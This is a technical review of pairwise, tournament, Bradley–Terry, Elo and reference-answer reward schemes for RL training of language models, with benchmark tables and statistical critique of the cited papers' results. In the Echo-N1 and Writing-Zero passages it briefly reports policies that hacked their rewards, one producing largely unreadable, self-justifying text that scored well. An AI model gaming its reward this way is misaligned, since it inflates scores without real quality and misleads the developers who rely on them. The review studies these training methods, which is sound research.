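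The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using a search engine and a web browser. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge, both in training and in the main test, Deep Research Bench. The experiments needed a test outside training because a relative training reward can't show whether the policy is improving.

The baselines include GRPO with one overall score per response, GRPO with a separate score for each of the five to seven items in a rubric, and GDPO, which normalises each item's scores separately before combining them. Another baseline is a round robin that rewards each response with its win rate.

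| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, rubric scores | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, rubric scores | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate from all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 bracket | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 brackets | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 brackets | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 brackets | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
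| 8 brackets | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| 1 tournament of heats | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 tournaments of heats | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 tournaments of heats | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 tournaments of heats | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 tournaments of heats | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The untrained model scores 32.13. The best tournament beats the win-rate reward by 6.03 points after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) and by 4.52 after two. *Tournament-GRPO* presents 4.52 as the lead over the strongest baseline, but GDPO scores slightly higher than the win-rate reward after two epochs, so the lead is 4.38.

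These leads come from comparing the best of ten tournament settings with a single run of the baseline. Each result comes from one training run, and the scores vary erratically with the number of repeats. After one epoch, going from three brackets to four lowers the score from 52.28 to 46.33, a drop nearly as large as the lead over the win-rate reward. After two epochs, four brackets score more than 7 points higher than three. With heats of four, eight repeats give the worst tournament score after one epoch and the best after two.

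*Tournament-GRPO* explains the pattern by the stage of training, arguing that brackets give a sharp signal early on, when responses differ widely, and that the larger heats are better at separating similar responses later. This doesn't explain why three repeats are much better than four at one point and much worse at the next. Random variation between runs would be enough to produce such jumps.

Averaging over the ten settings gives a fairer comparison with the win-rate reward. The average is 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, which reduces the lead to 0.9 and 1.2 points. The settings' scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points after one epoch and 3 after two. With that much variation, the best of ten equally good settings would be expected to score roughly as far above the average as the published winners do.

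The results with a different test judge favour tournaments more clearly. When Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored the models from the end of the first epoch, the one trained on win rates got 35.50, while those trained on one, two, three and four brackets got 38.64, 42.02, 38.71 and 43.06. But the order of three and four brackets was reversed, which is a further sign that the differences between repeat counts are mostly noise. Repeating the evaluation three times changed the scores by only about a tenth of a point, so the test is stable, but this doesn't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

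On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the tournaments' lead over the win-rate reward disappears. The win-rate reward scored 51.69, and the four bracket settings averaged 51.61. All of them beat the pointwise methods, the best of which reached 50.55. Tournaments also beat GRPO when the policy was smaller and when a different judge was used in training, but those experiments didn't include the win-rate reward. The evidence that comparisons work better than pointwise scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a tournament works better than a round robin.

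If tournaments have an advantage, it may come from the spacing of their rewards. One could test this by using the 28 verdicts of a round robin to calculate each response's average tournament points over all possible draws. Training on those averages would keep the extra weight on the best response while removing the randomness of the draw.

Reducing the number of judge calls saves proportionally less time. The run with three brackets took 67.8 hours, compared with 88.6 for the round robin. But four brackets took 73.1 hours with the same 28 calls as the round robin, so most of the three-bracket run's saving comes from something other than fewer calls. A single bracket used a quarter of the calls and took 59.7 hours. The pointwise methods averaged 11.5 hours.

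## Reasoning Arena: estimated strengths from the Bradley–Terry model

ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO compare responses because no program can check them. *Reasoning Arena* uses comparisons for mathematics and science problems with known answers, where a program gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. If all eight solutions in a group are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This happened in 43 to 47 per cent of groups in the paper's experiments. All-wrong groups were most common early in training, and all-right groups became more common as the policy improved.

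Ordinary training discards these groups and generates new solutions until the batch is full. *Reasoning Arena* instead sends these groups to an LLM judge. Mixed groups keep their verified rewards. The judge sees the problem, the correct answer and two solutions with their reasoning, called traces, and picks a winner or declares a tie.

The judge can rank two solutions even when both are right or both are wrong, as two published verdicts show. In the first, both solutions correctly counted nine functions, and the judge preferred the one that explained why the domain could contain no other points. In the second, the correct answer was 27. One solution guessed 41 with almost no working, while the other extrapolated a pattern from the first few cases and got 20. The judge preferred the second solution, partly because it attempted a derivation and partly because 20 is closer to 27. It is sensible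 to favor the attempt, but a close answer to a counting problem is weak evidence of good reasoning.

### Eighteen matches for eight traces

Traces finish at different times, and a full round robin can't end until the slowest one has been compared with all the others. *Reasoning Arena* therefore compares each newly finished trace with only three earlier ones: the current best, median and worst. The second trace to finish can be compared with only one other and the third with two, so a group of eight takes at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons instead of 28.

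Under such a schedule, some traces face stronger opponents than others, which distorts raw win rates. The fitted Bradley–Terry strengths correct for this, but *Reasoning Arena* still uses raw win rates to identify the current best, median and worst traces.

The fit maximises the logarithm of the verdicts' probability, which for strengths s is

$$\ell(s)=\sum_{\text{matches}}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})}}$$

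At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which gives

$$W_i=\sum_{j\in O(i)}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Here W_i is the number of matches that response i won, and O(i) is the set of opponents it met. The right-hand side is response i's expected number of wins against those opponents under the model. Fitting the model adjusts the strengths until every response's expected wins equal its actual wins.

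In the example of the four Lisbon plans, only A–B, B–C, C–D and A–D were compared, and every verdict was correct. Raw win rates gave B and C the same advantage of zero, although B faced the strongest plan, A, and C faced the weakest, D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B should win less often than C if the two are equally strong. They won equally often, so B's estimated strength must be higher. With *Reasoning Arena*'s penalty, described below, the strengths of A, B, C and D are 0.92, 0.18, −0.18 and −0.92. After z-scoring, the advantages are 1.39, 0.27, −0.27 and −1.39.

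The equation for a response's fitted strength contains its total wins and its list of opponents, but not which of them it beat. For a given number of wins, facing stronger opponents raises the response's strength, but beating a strong opponent and losing to a weak one earns no more direct credit than the reverse. This differs slightly from the description in *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, that a win over a strong opponent contributes more to a fitted strength than a win over a weak one.

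In a full round robin, each response is compared with all the others, so win rates need no correction for differences in opponents. The estimated strengths then always put the responses in the same order as their win rates. The spacing hardly changes either. If the judge compares all six pairs of plans and ranks them consistently, the penalised fit gives advantages of 1.35, 0.43, −0.43 and −1.35, compared with 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 from win rates.

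The fit can't compare two responses when no chain of matches connects them. With only A–B and C–D compared, A and C get equal strengths, as do B and D, and the second-best plan still gets an advantage of −1. *Reasoning Arena*'s schedule avoids this because every new trace is compared with at least one earlier trace. However, two late traces still get the same strength if both lose to the same best trace and beat the same median and worst traces, unless one of them later serves as an opponent.

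Analyses of the Bradley–Terry model often assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on the strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which uses the same model to pick the best of several candidate solutions, satisfies this assumption by pairing candidates at random. *Reasoning Arena* instead picks opponents by their results. The likelihood formula stays the same because those results are all in the data, but the usual accuracy guarantees don't automatically apply.

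### Unbeaten responses

The difference in strength between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other, so a response that wins 9 of 10 matches against a single opponent is estimated to be 2.2 stronger, and one that wins 99 of 100 is estimated to be 4.6 stronger. If a response wins all 10, its estimated strength has no finite value, because raising it always makes the verdicts more probable.

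Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, known since 1957, for the estimated strengths to be finite. However the responses are split into two sets, some response in each set must have beaten one in the other. A perfectly consistent judge's verdicts never meet this condition, because no response in the bottom half of the ranking beats one in the top half. Without some correction, the fit therefore gives no finite strengths for the groups with the most orderly verdicts.

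*Reasoning Arena* adds a penalty of half the sum of the squared strengths. It also enters every match twice, the second time with the two traces swapped, which doubles the weight of the verdicts relative to the penalty. The fitted strengths then satisfy

$$s_i=2\left(W_i-\sum_{j\in O(i)}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}\right)$$

An unbeaten trace now has a finite estimated strength, because its predicted number of wins can be somewhat lower than its actual number. Randomising the order in which the judge sees the two traces protects against position bias by turning it into noise. The paper presents the swapped copies as protection against this bias, but they contain no new judgement.

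A second setting, γ, also keeps strengths finite by counting a win as γ and a loss as 1 − γ, where γ is above one half and at most 1. At γ = 0.9, a trace that beats its only opponent is at most 2.2 stronger. The same γ applies to every win, so it doesn't reflect how confident the judge was in a particular verdict. Using the judge's actual probabilities may not help much. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranked 20 language models from a round robin and compared the result with the human-voted Chatbot Arena ranking. Fitting the judge's probabilities gave a rank correlation of 85.4 per cent, against 84.4 for hard verdicts.

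The strength of the penalty affects how far apart the rewards are. Suppose the judge compares all pairs of five responses, ordered from A (best) to E (worst), and makes one mistake, preferring E to B. The win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The table shows the z-scored advantages, with each win counted in full.

| Reward | A | B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.83 | 0.00 | −0.91 |
| Strength, *Reasoning Arena*'s penalty | 1.84 | −0.03 | −0.89 |
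| Strength, penalty 100 times weaker | 1.95 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Strength, penalty approaching zero | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

As the penalty weakens, A's estimated strength moves away from the others', and the differences among the other four vanish from the advantages. The mistake makes the verdicts among B, C, D and E contradictory, which keeps their strengths finite, but A is unbeaten, so only the penalty limits its strength. A single verdict that doesn't involve A therefore determines how much of the scale separates A from the rest. *Reasoning Arena*'s penalty is strong enough to prevent this, and the result is almost the same as the win rate.

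### From strengths to advantages

*Reasoning Arena* rescales the strengths so that the worst trace in a group gets 0 and the best gets 1, then z-scores them. As in Tournament-GRPO, z-scoring cancels the rescaling. It also partly undoes the effect of the penalty. Contradictory verdicts shrink the strengths towards zero, which reasonably reflects uncertainty, but z-scoring restores the advantages to full size, as it does with win rates. An all-wrong group ranked by contradictory verdicts therefore gets the same total squared advantage as a group separated by verified answers.

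Wu and colleagues' method for software agents, which ignores attempts near the middle of the ranking, limits the judge's influence more tightly. The policy acts as its own judge and labels each preference slight, clear or strong, and the fit gives these verdicts weights of 1, 2 and 3. After z-scoring the strengths, the method passes the larger deviations through a function that flattens out, so extreme strengths have little extra effect. In the main experiments, the bonus or penalty is at most 0.15 and applies only to failed attempts, so a failed attempt can never outscore one that passes the tests. Random rewards within the same limits did not reproduce the improvement. If every attempt in a group fails and the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the division scales the bonuses and penalties back up and undoes the limit.

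### Results on mathematics, science and code

The main experiment trained Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 1,500 steps, using the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The score below is the average over three years of the AIME mathematics competition, BeyondAIME, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The training data excluded coding.

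| Training reward | Groups judged | Judge calls per judged group | Solutions generated per step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers only | 0% | 0 | 908 | 46.3 |
| Pointwise judge for every group | 100% | 8 | 712 | 47.3 |
| Round robin for every group | 100% | 28 | 465 | 51.6 |
| Verified answers, pointwise judge for uniform groups | 47% | 8 | 660 | 51.3 |
| Verified answers, round robin and win rates for uniform groups | 45% | 28 | 459 | 53.5 |
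| Verified answers, 18 matches and strengths for uniform groups | 43% | 18 | 455 | 53.9 |

Using uniform groups instead of discarding them roughly halves the number of solutions the policy has to generate and raises the average by more than 7 points over verified answers alone. Part of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge, since the judge is a much larger model and now guides the policy on nearly half of the groups.

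The 2.2-point gap between the pointwise judge and the round robin overstates the case for comparing solutions rather than scoring them. The pointwise judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, so it probably left many groups tied, and a finer scale would have made the comparison fairer. The 660 solutions per step are also evidence of ties, because training still had to replace many groups.

The last two rows provide almost no evidence on whether strengths work better than win rates, because the schedule and the scoring rule changed together. The averages differ by only 0.4 points, but win rates were ahead by about 3 points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and strengths were ahead by 4.4 on AIME 2026. The missing test is the 18-match schedule with raw win rates. Fitting strengths to the full round robin would be less informative, since the advantages would hardly change.

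The shorter schedule didn't save time in this experiment either. Compared with training on verified answers alone, a step took 41 per cent less time with the round robin and 27 per cent less with 18 matches. The policy trained with 18 matches wrote longer traces, which may explain the difference. Neither figure includes the time spent running the judge.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, follow the same model on a different scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the conversion: a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of strength is about 174 points. After each game, a player's rating R changes by

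$$R\leftarrow R+K\,(S-E)$$

where S is the result (1, 0.5 or 0), E is the result the model expected, and K sets the size of the change. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. As Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, points out, this is gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, one game at a time and with steps that never get smaller. It suits chess, where results arrive over years. A training group's verdicts are all available at once, and processing them one by one makes the ratings depend on their order.

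Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three equal strengths and therefore equal rewards. Elo updates applied in that order, with K = 32 and starting ratings of 1500, give A 1498.5, B 1500.7 and C 1500.8. These differences are tiny, but if the three were the whole group, z-scoring would turn them into advantages of −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72. A ranks lowest only because its loss came last. If the games are repeated in the same order, A settles about 17 points below the others.

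*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used Elo ratings from pairwise verdicts as rewards for training a language model. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested Elo ratings, with K = 32. It went through the verdicts up to 100 times, stopping earlier if no rating changed by more than 0.01 in a pass. When the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the ratings are still drifting apart after 100 passes, so the limit on passes restricts how far apart they get, as the penalty does in *Reasoning Arena*.

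They compared several rules applied to verdicts on all pairs, which *Reasoning Arena* does not do. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 chat prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the results on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Bradley–Terry strengths, no penalty | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
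| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Strengths and win rates perform about equally well, as expected in a full round robin. The HodgeRank row shows that the smaller gaps mean little. HodgeRank chooses scores whose differences are as close as possible to 1 for each win and −1 for each loss. When every pair has been compared, each response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the group size. Without ties, z-scoring these scores gives exactly the same advantages as z-scoring win rates. HodgeRank's lead of 0.9 points must therefore come from the handling of ties or from chance.

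The experiment's result for strengths doesn't test the penalised fit in *Reasoning Arena*. The published procedure takes the logarithm of a quantity that is zero for any response without a win, and a consistent ranking always includes such a response. The code must have replaced the resulting infinite value somehow, and the choice of replacement affects the spacing between strengths.

### One number per response

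A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, each with its own win probability. The Bradley–Terry model has to reproduce all 28 probabilities from seven differences in strength, so it can be tested. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time. If repeated judging gives 60 per cent instead, no set of strengths fits all three figures.

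Such failures occur even in games with clear winners. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which the Bradley–Terry model poorly fitted the results of matches between about 200 chess programs. For LLM judges, the test would require judging the same pairs many times, but *Reasoning Arena* judges each pair at most once.

A single cycle is consistent with the model, which predicts a cycle one time in four when three responses are equally strong. Liu and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, but accept that some may be genuine, for example when one response is more accurate and another more creative. A genuine cycle would recur each time the judge compared the same responses.

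A complete cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, does little harm to the fit. The three responses get equal strengths if they have the same results against everyone else. An incomplete cycle does more harm. Suppose the schedule leaves out the match between A and C, which C would have won. With *Reasoning Arena*'s penalty, the fit then predicts that A would beat C 79 per cent of the time. If these three were the whole group, the advantages of A, B and C would be 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With the missing verdict, all three would be zero. If the schedule had left out the match between A and B instead, B would have ranked first.

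## Win rates against fixed or sampled reference answers

The average win rate in a round robin is always one half because each win for one response is a loss for another. If the judge instead compares each response with answers written before training, the responses can all have high win rates or all have low ones.

*Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trains models this way on tasks with no single correct answer, such as telling a joke or giving supportive advice. Before training, it gathers a small set of reference answers that span a range of quality, and ranks them. The judge then compares each new response y with all K references, and the reward is the share it beats:

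$$r(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(y\succ z_k)$$

Here z_k is the k-th reference, and the set of references stays the same throughout training. Comparing a group of eight responses with K references takes 8K comparisons. That is 24 comparisons for three references and 32 for four, while a round robin takes 28.

The paper likens this score to an Elo rating. The two order responses the same way, because every response faces the same opponents and more wins always mean a higher fitted strength. But equal differences in win rate don't correspond to equal differences in strength. The formula also doesn't use the ranking of the references. With four references, a response that loses only to the strongest gets 0.75, the same as one that loses only to the weakest. The ranking does help in choosing references that cover the whole range of strength.

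*Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. According to the paper, the fixed references keep the scores stable and make them much less sensitive to occasional mistakes by the judge.

### Level, resolution and saturation

Suppose four reference plans for a day in Lisbon have qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and the judge always picks the better plan. The table shows a policy that writes four plans at each of three stages of training.

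| Stage | Quality of the plans | Rewards | Mean reward | Z-scored advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2.5, 3, 4.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Middle | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Late | 8.5, 9, 9.2, 9.6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A round robin would give the same four advantages at every stage, from −1.34 to 1.34, and a mean reward of 0.5. With fixed references, the mean reward rises as the plans improve, so a developer can compare it between training steps, although GRPO subtracts it when computing advantages.

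The spacing of the references limits what the reward can distinguish. In the middle stage, the plans of quality 4.5 and 5.5 get equal rewards, while those of 5.5 and 6.5 do not, although both pairs are one point apart. Only the reference at 6 separates any of the plans. The judge gives all four plans the same verdict against each of the other three references, so 12 of the 16 comparisons have no effect on the advantages. If the judge is uncertain, the plan of quality 5.5 may beat the reference at 6 more often than the plan of quality 4.5 does. It then earns a higher reward on average, though the two may still tie in any one group.

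In the late stage, every plan beats every reference and learning stops, even though the best plan is more than a point better than the worst. With a real judge, wrong verdicts can still produce nonzero advantages at this stage. If eight responses should beat all four references but each verdict has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, 48 per cent of groups contain at least one mistake. A single mistake gives one response a reward of 0.75 and the others 1, and z-scoring turns this into an advantage of −2.65 for that response, the lowest possible in a group of eight.

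With fixed references, a wrong verdict changes only one response's reward, by 1/K, whereas in a round robin it changes two. This limits the effect of mistakes when the responses in a group beat widely different numbers of references. Near saturation, however, wrong verdicts may be the only reason the rewards differ.

### One reference per prompt

Some methods use a single reference. A baseline in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each response a binary reward for its comparison with an answer by GPT-4o. If each of eight responses has the same chance p of winning, the probability that all eight get the same reward is

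$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

If all eight responses in a group get the same verdict against the reference, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves every advantage at zero. Suppose each response beats the reference independently with probability p. The chance of a unanimous group is under 1 per cent when p is 0.5, 43 per cent when p is 0.9, and 66 per cent when p is 0.95. It is also 43 per cent when p is 0.1 and 66 per cent when p is 0.05, so a reference that is far too strong produces as many groups with no training signal as one that is far too weak.

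Lei, Li and colleagues (*Writing-RL*, 2025) tested references of different quality while training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts. The judge, Qwen-Plus, gave a response 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They trained the model with PPO, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already learned from worked examples of writing and scored 83.71 on the benchmark WritingBench.

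| Source of the reference | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|
| The policy's own earlier response | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that weak references saturate quickly and that very strong ones make rewards too rare early in training. The second problem is clear in the scores, since training against the best answers left the model worse than it was before training. Saturation had little visible effect on scores. The model trained against the policy's own responses scored only 0.18 points below the one trained against Qwen-Plus's, less than the standard deviation of 0.23 between repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus run.

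In the same setting, a pointwise judge raised the score only to 84.50. That judge didn't see a reference answer, so the gap of about 2.5 points doesn't isolate the effect of comparing answers.

The method also always shows the judge the reference first and the policy's response second. Lei and colleagues expect the judge to favour the first response, and want the policy to overcome this handicap. Using one order takes half as many calls as judging in both. The bias also affects all the policy's responses alike, so it works much like a slightly stronger reference. If two responses from the same group were compared with each other, the bias would favour one over the other.

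Using a win probability instead of a binary verdict gives a finer-grained reward without more reference answers. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, uses a preference model's estimate of the probability that a response beats a fixed high-quality answer. It reports that this reduced reward hacking compared with using the preference model's raw score, but did not eliminate it.

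This may be partly because the reward rises little once a response already scores well above the reference. If the probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, going from level with the reference to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 points above to 6 adds only 0.016.

Z-scoring can cancel this restraint once the whole group is far above the reference. Four responses that score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference have win probabilities of 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, and GRPO would give them advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. Learning continues, whereas it would stop with hard verdicts, but it depends on differences of a few hundredths between the judge's probabilities.

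### Harder references

Lei and colleagues address saturation by replacing a reference once the policy beats it. For each prompt, they collect answers from the initial policy and four stronger models, and a pointwise judge sorts them by quality. Each prompt starts with the weakest answer as its reference and moves to the next one when a response wins its comparison. After a tie or a loss, the prompt keeps the same reference.

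The experiment compared this schedule with a static one, which splits the data into two parts of different difficulty, and with no schedule. The average is over three writing benchmarks, and the standard deviation is over three runs.

| Schedule | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| None | 86.51 | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Static | 86.40 | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
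| Next reference after a win | 87.23 | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

Training with moving references scores about 1.1 points higher than training without a schedule, a difference well outside the variation between runs. Its 0.66-point lead over the static schedule is much less certain.

One win is a weak requirement for promotion. A policy with a one-in-five chance of beating a reference will pass it after five attempts on average, and the algorithm never moves a prompt back down. A prompt can therefore reach a reference that the policy almost never beats, the situation that did so much harm in the earlier experiment. Requiring several wins would make this less likely but would keep easy references in use for longer. The list also ends after five answers, so win rates can still saturate against the last one.

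Prompts with little room for improvement saturate early under any schedule. Lei and colleagues filter them out before training by keeping only the prompts where the best reference scores furthest above the policy's own answer. Training on this subset gave a WritingBench score of 86.98, compared with 85.91 for training on all the prompts.

Rewards from before and after a reference is replaced aren't comparable. Suppose the policy beats a reference 80 per cent of the time, and the next reference is 2 units stronger on the Bradley–Terry scale. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a win rate of 35 per cent against the new reference, so the training curve would drop sharply even though the policy hasn't changed. References are also replaced at different times for different prompts, so the average reward mixes wins over weak references with wins over strong ones.

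Adding references while keeping the old ones preserves more of the record of the policy's progress. If references of quality 8.8 and 9.4 join the original four in the Lisbon example, the late plans get rewards of 0.67, 0.83, 0.83 and 1, so training can continue. The mean drops from 1 to 0.83, but the share of wins over the original four is still 1 and can be compared with earlier steps. This takes 50% more comparisons, even though the original references no longer separate any of the plans. Training against only the new references and occasionally testing the policy against the old set would take fewer.

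The references are a modest expense. Lei and colleagues report that building their dataset required a one-time outlay of about $609 in API fees and 76 GPU hours, while each training run required $54 and 192 GPU hours.

### A reference drawn from the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered using a good response from the previous round as the reference for the next, but rejected the idea because an improving policy soon surpasses such a reference. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), draws a new reference at random from the current group. In ArenaRL, a response from the group also serves as a common opponent, but only to seed the bracket.

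The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to compare pieces of writing. For each pair, it writes criteria and a critique, then scores both responses from 0 to 10. A response gets 1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 if it ties or scores lower. BRPO uses these values directly as advantages, without z-scoring. A group of 16 responses requires 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 in a round robin.

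A response with a within-group win rate of w beats a randomly drawn opponent with probability w, so without ties its average advantage is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. This is again the centred rank from evolution strategies. BRPO therefore estimates each response's within-group win rate from one match. The estimate is crude because a middling response, which should get an advantage near zero, always gets 1 or −1. The errors are also shared, because every response is compared with the same opponent. If the reference is the fourth-best response, three responses get 1 and twelve get −1.

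Jia and colleagues say that BRPO needs no normalisation because the expected advantage is zero. The expectation is zero if every comparison has a winner and the judge votes once. They also tried a version with two votes, in which a response gets 1 if it wins both and −1 otherwise. If two responses are equally good and the votes are independent coin tosses, a response wins both a quarter of the time, and the average advantage is −0.5.

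To avoid unusually strong or weak references, BRPO discards any group whose average advantage exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. But the average depends on the reference's rank, not on how unusual its quality is. If the verdicts fit a single ordering and the reference itself gets no advantage, the rule discards every group whose reference ranks in the top three or bottom three of sixteen, which is 37.5 per cent of groups. If the judge decided every comparison by coin toss, the rule would discard fewer than 1 per cent, so it keeps more groups when verdicts are random than when they are consistent.

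The pairwise judge did little better than chance, agreeing with human preferences on 57.5 per cent of pairs in one in-house writing test and 54.8 per cent in another. A pointwise reward model trained on more data agreed on 64.7 and 62.8 per cent. Training with the pairwise judge still gave better results on an in-house set of 211 requests, which a separate reward model scored.

| Starting model and training | WritingBench | In-house requests |
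|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pointwise reward model, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO, two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| In-house fine-tuned model, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Pointwise reward model, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score had degenerated into producing largely unreadable text, so Jia and colleagues attribute its score to reward hacking. Its responses were 45 per cent longer than those of the BRPO model from the same starting point and contained seven times as much needless self-justification.

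The contrast is smaller for the fine-tuned model. Human evaluators compared 166 pairs of responses and preferred BRPO's in 28, GRPO's in 18, and neither in 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. Against the fine-tuned model without further training, BRPO won 47 to 13, which is a clear improvement.

The experiments changed both the judge and the reward rule, so they can't show whether a sampled reference works better than a fixed one or a round robin. A run with the same judge and a fixed set of references would help separate the effects of the two changes. BRPO's reward doesn't saturate as the policy improves, because the reference improves with it. For the same reason, the average reward doesn't measure that improvement, and Jia and colleagues tracked training with the separate reward model.

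## What a win-rate update optimises and which judge errors it withstands

According to Yu, each update on within-group win rates raises the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. The average reward stays at one half because the policy's responses are compared only with each other. We can use Yu's result to work out when the update goes wrong and which judge errors it tolerates.

### A frozen opponent

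Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The other responses in a group are independent samples from the policy π, so a response's average result against them is an unbiased estimate of how it would do against a fresh sample y′:

$$W_\pi(y)=P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)$$

Averaged over many groups, the update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_{\pi_\theta}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[W_{\pi_\theta}(y)\big]\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}$$

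On the right, training adjusts θ′, while the opponent's parameters θ stay fixed.

Suppose a policy writes a good plan 30 per cent of the time and a poor one otherwise, and the good plan always beats the poor one. If training raises the share of good plans to 40 per cent, the new policy beats the old one in 28 per cent of comparisons (0.4 × 0.7) and loses in 18 per cent (0.6 × 0.3). Against itself, it wins 24 per cent and loses 24 per cent. The update is based on the comparison with the old policy, and the new policy becomes the opponent before the next step.

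Yu's proof assumes that GRPO does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. With consistent hard verdicts, the standard deviation is the same in every group, so the result still holds after the division. When a group's verdicts contradict each other, the division gives that group more weight than the frozen-opponent objective does.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that ordinary GRPO has the same objective when the group contains only two responses. Z-scoring two different rewards always gives 1 and −1, whether the rewards are 0.90 and 0.20 or 0.90 and 0.89. It keeps only the sign of the difference, so it turns even a pointwise judge's scores into pairwise verdicts. As the group grows, the objective of z-scored GRPO moves from win rates towards average scores, and in very large groups it becomes the gain in expected reward over the old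 policy, divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The mean win rate is constant, so its gradient is zero, but GRPO still gets a useful update from win rates. Gao and colleagues explain this with a theorem about rewards that depend on the other responses in the group.

Bay and Yearick show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in GRPO's normalisation that changes the objective, because subtracting the mean only rescales the update. This assumes that a response does not affect the other responses' rewards. If it does, the mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward includes that effect.

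Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total that the other responses can expect when y is in their group. The expected update then points along

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The value of α depends on the method. The true gradient of the group's mean reward has α = 1, because it gives a response full credit for its effect on the other responses' rewards. A baseline from outside the group gives α = 0. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has α = −1/(G − 1), so it penalises a response for raising the others' rewards, which Gao and colleagues call a tournament.

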